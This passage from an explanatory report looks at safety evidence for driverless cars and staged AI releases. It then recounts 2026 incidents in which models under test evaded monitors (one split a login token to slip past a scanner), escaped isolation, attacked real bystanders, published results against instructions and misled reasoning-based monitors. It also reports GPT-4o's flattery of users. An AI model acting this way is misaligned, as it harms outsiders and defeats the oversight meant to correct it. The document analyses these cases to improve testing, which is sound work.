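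The newest figures for serious injuries may still change. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the cars drove about 51 million miles. The benchmark predicts about eight serious crashes over that distance, but Waymo's total seems to have stayed at three. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after seeing the police report, and lists its severity as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

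The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to support conclusions. A low crash rate on city streets is only indirect evidence about driving at 65 miles per hour.

### The independent study and the Austin result

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, published its own comparison for July 2021 to December 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The driverless rate was 68% lower, or roughly 60% to 76% lower after allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure.

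Human drivers' crashes enter official records mainly when somebody calls the police, but federal rules made driverless car companies report even scrapes. The IIHS researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736. They may have misjudged some, but they would have had to miss about 140 reportable Waymo crashes for Waymo's actual record to be no better than that of human drivers.

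Researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its mileage. They found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, for example, but federal rules did not require Cruise to disclose its miles. California's new rules do require companies to report mileage.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo began limited driverless operation in 2024, it was 4% higher, but IIHS notes that the Austin sample was small. If a city's result were based on two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the measured rate to 3.6 times as high. The Austin figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the cars were safer than human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

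A driverless car company that expands to a new city starts with no local evidence of safety. A good record elsewhere is a reason to expect good results, but the first few million miles in the new city can reveal only a large increase in common crashes.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site about street safety, calls that standard far too low. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles, leaving out those crashes would lower the human death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. The distance driverless cars would need to cover without a death would then rise from 275 million miles to about 470 million.

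Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today, while a careful driver is a better standard for what a company should be able to build. Comparing the cars with recent models instead of all human-driven vehicles seems to make little difference. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles, and 90% fewer than for recent models.

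Location matters more. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but its human benchmarks for the two cities are 6.71 and 2.49. This difference in benchmarks is the main reason Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. IIHS found the opposite pattern, with much weaker results in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA suggests that the IIHS result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes the police record.

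Waymo also raises its human benchmark for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make its real advantage larger than reported.

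Mismatched units could distort the comparison more than any of these choices. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

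### Miles driven with old software

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who observes that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's cars have changed many times over their 271 million miles. The company combines the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few for each.

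The average probably understates how safe the current cars are. Waymo counted 34 crashes with airbag deployments in its first 71.1 million miles and about 46 in the next 200 million. The rate fell by half, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. The drop is too large to be due to chance, though new cities and changes in how Waymo selects crashes may explain part of it.

The same averaging could hide a bad update. Waymo has recently driven about 17 million miles a month, which at its average crash rate would mean about 11 injury crashes. An update that doubled that rate would bring about 23, which the company could hardly overlook. But if the update also doubled the rate of serious crashes, their expected number would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.4 a month, and most months would still have none. Developers therefore need to watch common events to protect people from rare ones, and this works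 only if the two rise together.

### Whether common crashes predict deaths

For years, the best-known common event in California was the disengagement, meaning any time the car stopped driving itself. Companies had to report every disengagement, even routine and precautionary ones. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A company whose safety drivers took over at the slightest doubt would have looked worse than one whose drivers waited. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, along with hard braking and cars that become stuck. These events are closer to danger, but companies have to recognise which takeovers followed a failure.

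Injury crashes are a much better guide, but fewer injuries do not prove fewer deaths, just as more detected cancers did not prove that the Swedish mammography method was better. The kinds of crash that Waymo avoids are encouraging. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, and those involving pedestrians were 93% below it. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below it and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In many of these, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

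Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes that lead human drivers to cause fatal crashes, but it doesn't show whether they avoid mistakes that only a machine would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

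A rare but deadly software fault could greatly raise the death rate while barely changing the totals for common crashes. Suppose a fault killed one person per 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, it would add about 2.7 deaths. With three other serious crashes, the total would be about six, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. That is still a 90% reduction in serious crashes, even though the fleet would be about as deadly as human drivers.

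Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. This estimate is rough because the human rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate.

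At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and the company's figures include crashes that other people caused. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo car. With two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate of 1.09. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. At its recent pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, which would be enough to show a rate below the human one only if there were no more deaths by then.

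## Limited releases and harm done during testing

Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to learn how often they crash, and chatbot developers likewise learn about the rarest harms mostly from real use. A limited release keeps the number of people harmed in the process small. Developers usually give a new system to their own staff first, then selected partners, then a small share of users, and finally everyone. They can pause or go back at any step.

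### Widening a release in steps

Suppose a chatbot will eventually handle ten million conversations a day and causes a certain harm once in 100,000 conversations. The table shows how long each step would need to last for a 95% chance of at least one case. The figures for staff and partners are invented.

| Who has the system | Conversations a day | Average harms a day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
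|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 0.02 | 150 days |
| Selected partners | 20,000 | 0.2 | 15 days |
| 1% of users | 100,000 | 1 | 3 days |
| 10% of users | 1,000,000 | 10 | 7 hours |
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 100 | 43 minutes |

Three days with 1% of users is enough only if the developer learns of every harm at once. In practice many people never report a harm, and some harms take weeks to come to light. If N is the number of conversations a day, p the harm rate, s the share of harms that somebody reports and d the delay in days before a report arrives, the time needed is about:

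days ≈ d + 3/(N × p × s)

If people report one harm in ten, and reports take 14 days to arrive, the 1% release has to last 44 days instead of three. About 44 harms will have occurred by then.

A developer who gives the system to everyone after three days without a report would do far worse. By day 17 the chatbot would have caused about 1,400 harms, and the developer would have only a 26% chance of having received even one report. Reports would then start arriving at about ten a day.

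The developer can avoid some of this delay by grading conversations instead of waiting for complaints. During a 1% release, it can grade every conversation for the same cost as grading one in 100 after full release. Grading doesn't detect harms that occur outside the conversation, such as when a patient follows plausible advice and falls ill a month later. To detect those, the developer needs a comparison group that stays on the old version, as in the trials with people.

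### Who gets the system first

The calculation also depends on early users resembling later ones, and they seldom do. Staff know the product's weaknesses, partners have professional reasons to use it, and volunteers tend to be enthusiasts.

Suppose people new to chatbots hold 10% of all conversations but only 1% of those in a volunteer test. If a harm occurs in one in 10,000 of their conversations and never in anyone else's, its rate is one in 100,000 overall but one in a million in the test. At 100,000 conversations a day, the test would have to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of revealing the harm, compared with three days if newcomers held 10% of the test's conversations.

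Choosing the 1% at random solves this problem, and developers of hosted systems can do it easily. But an attacker who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one into the group. An invitation-only release keeps most attackers out, so it provides almost no evidence about what they would do.

Early users can also make a system look worse than it is. Enthusiasts test a new model's limits more than most people do, and staff are more likely to report problems. Developers should therefore publish the results of a limited release along with how they chose its users.

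### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

In the best-known early staged release, OpenAI published progressively larger versions of a model instead of giving more users access to the same one. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

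The stages gave researchers time to study the smaller models. They found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, people ran the published models on their own computers, where OpenAI could not count the uses or see the output, so it could not tell how much use that finding covered. Two graduate students had released their own copy of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model restricted access less than it seemed to.

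OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, scored well in offline tests, and a small group of users liked it in a trial against the old version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user tests and finished releasing the update on April 25. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed poor decisions. On April 28, OpenAI began a rollback that took about a day.

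A larger test of the same kind would not have helped, because flattery was common in the new version and people often like it. More users would only have made the favourable result more precise. OpenAI later acknowledged that none of the tests it used to decide on releases checked for flattery. Checking a few dozen ordinary conversations for it would probably have revealed the problem. The full release exposed it within days because many people saw the replies and could object publicly, whereas the comparison had mainly recorded whether users were pleased.

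OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when metrics looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try an update first. The first change addresses what went wrong. Volunteers may give better comments than randomly chosen users, but their comments can't show how common a fault will be.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, remained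 in the invitation-only programme and lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The restricted stage provided evidence about what Mythos could do. In June, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. But its use by security teams who had agreed to do defensive work could show little about how criminals would use it. Evidence about Fable 5's safeguards against ordinary attackers had to come from red teaming and the general release.

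Anthropic also used automated monitoring to measure how often the model misbehaved. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's digest of the Mythos Preview system card, the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than one in 500,000.

Such low rates can coexist with very high rates in particular situations. After the incidents described below, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could not be solved without going beyond its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. If only one task in a million resembled that exercise, the model's average rate across all its work would hardly change, but a customer who set such a task would face about an 80% chance of a severely harmful action.

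### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out three stages for the company's most capable models: research, use by staff and release to outside users. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model advances to the next stage. The table draws on EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and a longer Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

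| Stage | What OpenAI examines before the model enters it | Main protection during it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | – | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring |
| Staff use | Whether the model behaves as intended, whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, and how it handles replayed coding tasks | The model's own behaviour, misuse classifiers, and monitoring of all use |
| Outside release | More safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders | The model's own behaviour, misuse classifiers, and investigation of suspicious users |

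Releasing a model to staff is riskier than the small number of users suggests, because the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and the systems it runs on. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, since a mistake or a deliberate evasion can affect real systems directly. By default, it therefore requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to run a checker that judges possibly dangerous actions and returns them to the user.

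OpenAI had already found failures through staff use of the long-running model mentioned earlier. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could have passed a check on single actions, so OpenAI now monitors whole tasks. When OpenAI replayed the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged all the missed ones minor.

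OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the company did not say how many tasks the model carried out in that time, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion.

The 2026 reviews have delayed releases. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and some other models because it needed longer to satisfy its safety standards. But the company still judges its own evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither published account mentions a maximum harm rate or a minimum exposure for passing a review, so readers can't tell how much staff use without serious harm is enough. At 2,000 conversations a day, a month of staff use without harm would give an upper bound of only one in 20,000 on the harm rate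 per conversation.

### When tests harm outsiders

Staged release limits harm to users, but an AI agent can also harm people outside the test. From July 25 to 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran several models through cybersecurity exercises with their safety filters off and with internet access. According to the institute's statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

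Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents under test tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. In a follow-up published in October, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Attacks did not become less frequent, so better instructions alone would not have protected the maintainer.

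The behaviour was common under these conditions. It occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8%), and at that rate 35 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A short trial on a simulated internet might have revealed the problem before anyone gave the agents access to the real one.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

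Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases. During tests and staff use, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the effects were minimal and that it informed each agency.

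OpenAI's most serious incident also happened during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, models under evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

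### Testing without the internet

After these incidents, developers cut many of their tests off from the internet. Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It had already built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The UK institute chose finer control over which parts of the network an agent can reach, and real-time monitoring.

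OpenAI now trains its most capable models offline and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new paths to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. This is a good use of red teaming because the developer can close the escape routes that the models find.

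When isolation fails during testing, it matters how quickly the model can be stopped. On September 20, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the task ran on for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) attributes the delay to a stop mechanism that failed. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A central control can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the most capable research models also stop producing output if the control breaks down.

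Offline tests protect outsiders, but their results are harder to interpret because a model may correctly identify its surroundings as simulated. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. Mythos 5 had made similar statements during the original incident, when it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

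Isolation also postpones some of the risk. If a model first gets access to the live internet during staff use, that stage is also the first test of how it behaves on other people's websites. A developer could make the change more gradual by starting with a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part, then adding more.

### Consent and bystanders

Patients in a drug trial agree to take part after hearing the risks explained, but users in a 1% release have usually accepted only general terms of service and may not know they have a new version. This is defensible for a routine update, since developers could not run a chatbot if every change required signed consent, and the old version has risks too. It is much harder to defend when the developer suspects a particular serious harm. The developer should then tell users about the risk and let them keep the old version.

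Bystanders don't get even that choice. Neither the open-source maintainer nor Hugging Face had agreed to be part of a security exercise. Pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with test cars either, but a public authority sets the conditions for driving those cars there. California's case against OpenAI relies instead on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices.

Testers owe outsiders at least prompt notice, because people can't protect themselves from something they don't know about. In one of the cases behind Anthropic's October report, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police had marked the tip as spam, and that they said it was unacceptable that two months passed before they learned where it came from. The tip did little damage, but if detectives had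 believed a false tip, it could have harmed an innocent person long before anyone corrected it.

To limit harm to bystanders, a developer can test on copies of websites, use accounts and companies it has set up itself, and pay for any damage. It should also count harms to outsiders separately, because complaints from users won't reveal them. For example, a software maintainer who receives a malicious contribution from a model has no account with the model's developer and may not know that a model wrote it.

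### Watching a system after release

After full release, a developer can learn of harms from three main sources: incident reports, samples of ordinary traffic and automated monitors. Reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, but they are late and incomplete. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the harm rate, provided that the graders can recognise the harm. Monitors can cover all traffic, though mostly for dangers that their designers had in mind. (OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with later traffic is one way of using such samples.)

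Monitoring single conversations can miss a harmful task that someone has split among several accounts. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents and human reviewers together to investigate and collect evidence across accounts. They look for misuse in hacking and biology, and for misconduct by OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its later risk assessments.

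A developer that stores its records can search them again once it knows what to look for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. In this second search, the company found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first that there were no others of that severity, but it could still have missed incidents that showed none of the signs or that Claude misjudged.

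That judgement can fail when a monitor relies on the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors reliably caught it. A monitor that looks only at actions and their effects would at least not be misled by the model's reasoning.

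The blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause its long-running model but rejected monitoring as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around restrictions, because they will get better at evading them. This is a fair criticism of plans that rely on monitors alone. It also makes a clean record harder to interpret, since a fall in detected evasions may mean that the model evades less or that it hides its evasions better. Developers can check which by planting known evasions in the traffic and measuring how many the monitors catch.

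### When to withdraw a system

Developers should decide before release what would make them withdraw a system, because it is hard to be impartial about a product that millions of people are already using. The UK government's older paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting risk thresholds in advance and being prepared to pause if the planned safeguards were missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar commitments in developers' policies, including promises to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

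A trigger based on abilities would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which required no new ability. Developers also need triggers based on counts of harm. Suppose graders normally confirm two harms a week during a limited release, and the developer will pause it after any week with seven or more. If nothing has changed, this causes a false alarm about once in four years. If an update triples the harm rate, the pause comes after two and a half weeks on average. Lowering the trigger to five harms shortens that to about ten days but causes a false alarm every four or five months. (The formal stopping rules described earlier make the same trade-off more efficiently.)

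For a death or a break-in, one confirmed case should be enough to reduce exposure while the developer investigates. The developer can do this without shutting the whole system down, by restoring the previous version, removing a tool such as web access, or limiting access to the previous group of users. Restoring the previous version is possible only if the developer has kept it ready to run, as OpenAI had when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o.

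Withdrawing a system does not undo what it has already done. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a gap in its isolation, then published its solution to a public contest on training small language models, despite instructions to post results only on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. This did little harm, but a working attack on a bank's software would have spread the same way.

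Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 can still run it, and far more capable models have since been published the same way. The publisher can't sample the traffic, count the uses or restore an older version. It could offer the model as a hosted service first, but that would test it together with filters, account checks and monitoring. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave those out and can also train the model further to remove its refusals. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on tests of the model without its safeguards, including versions that testers have deliberately retrained to be harmful.
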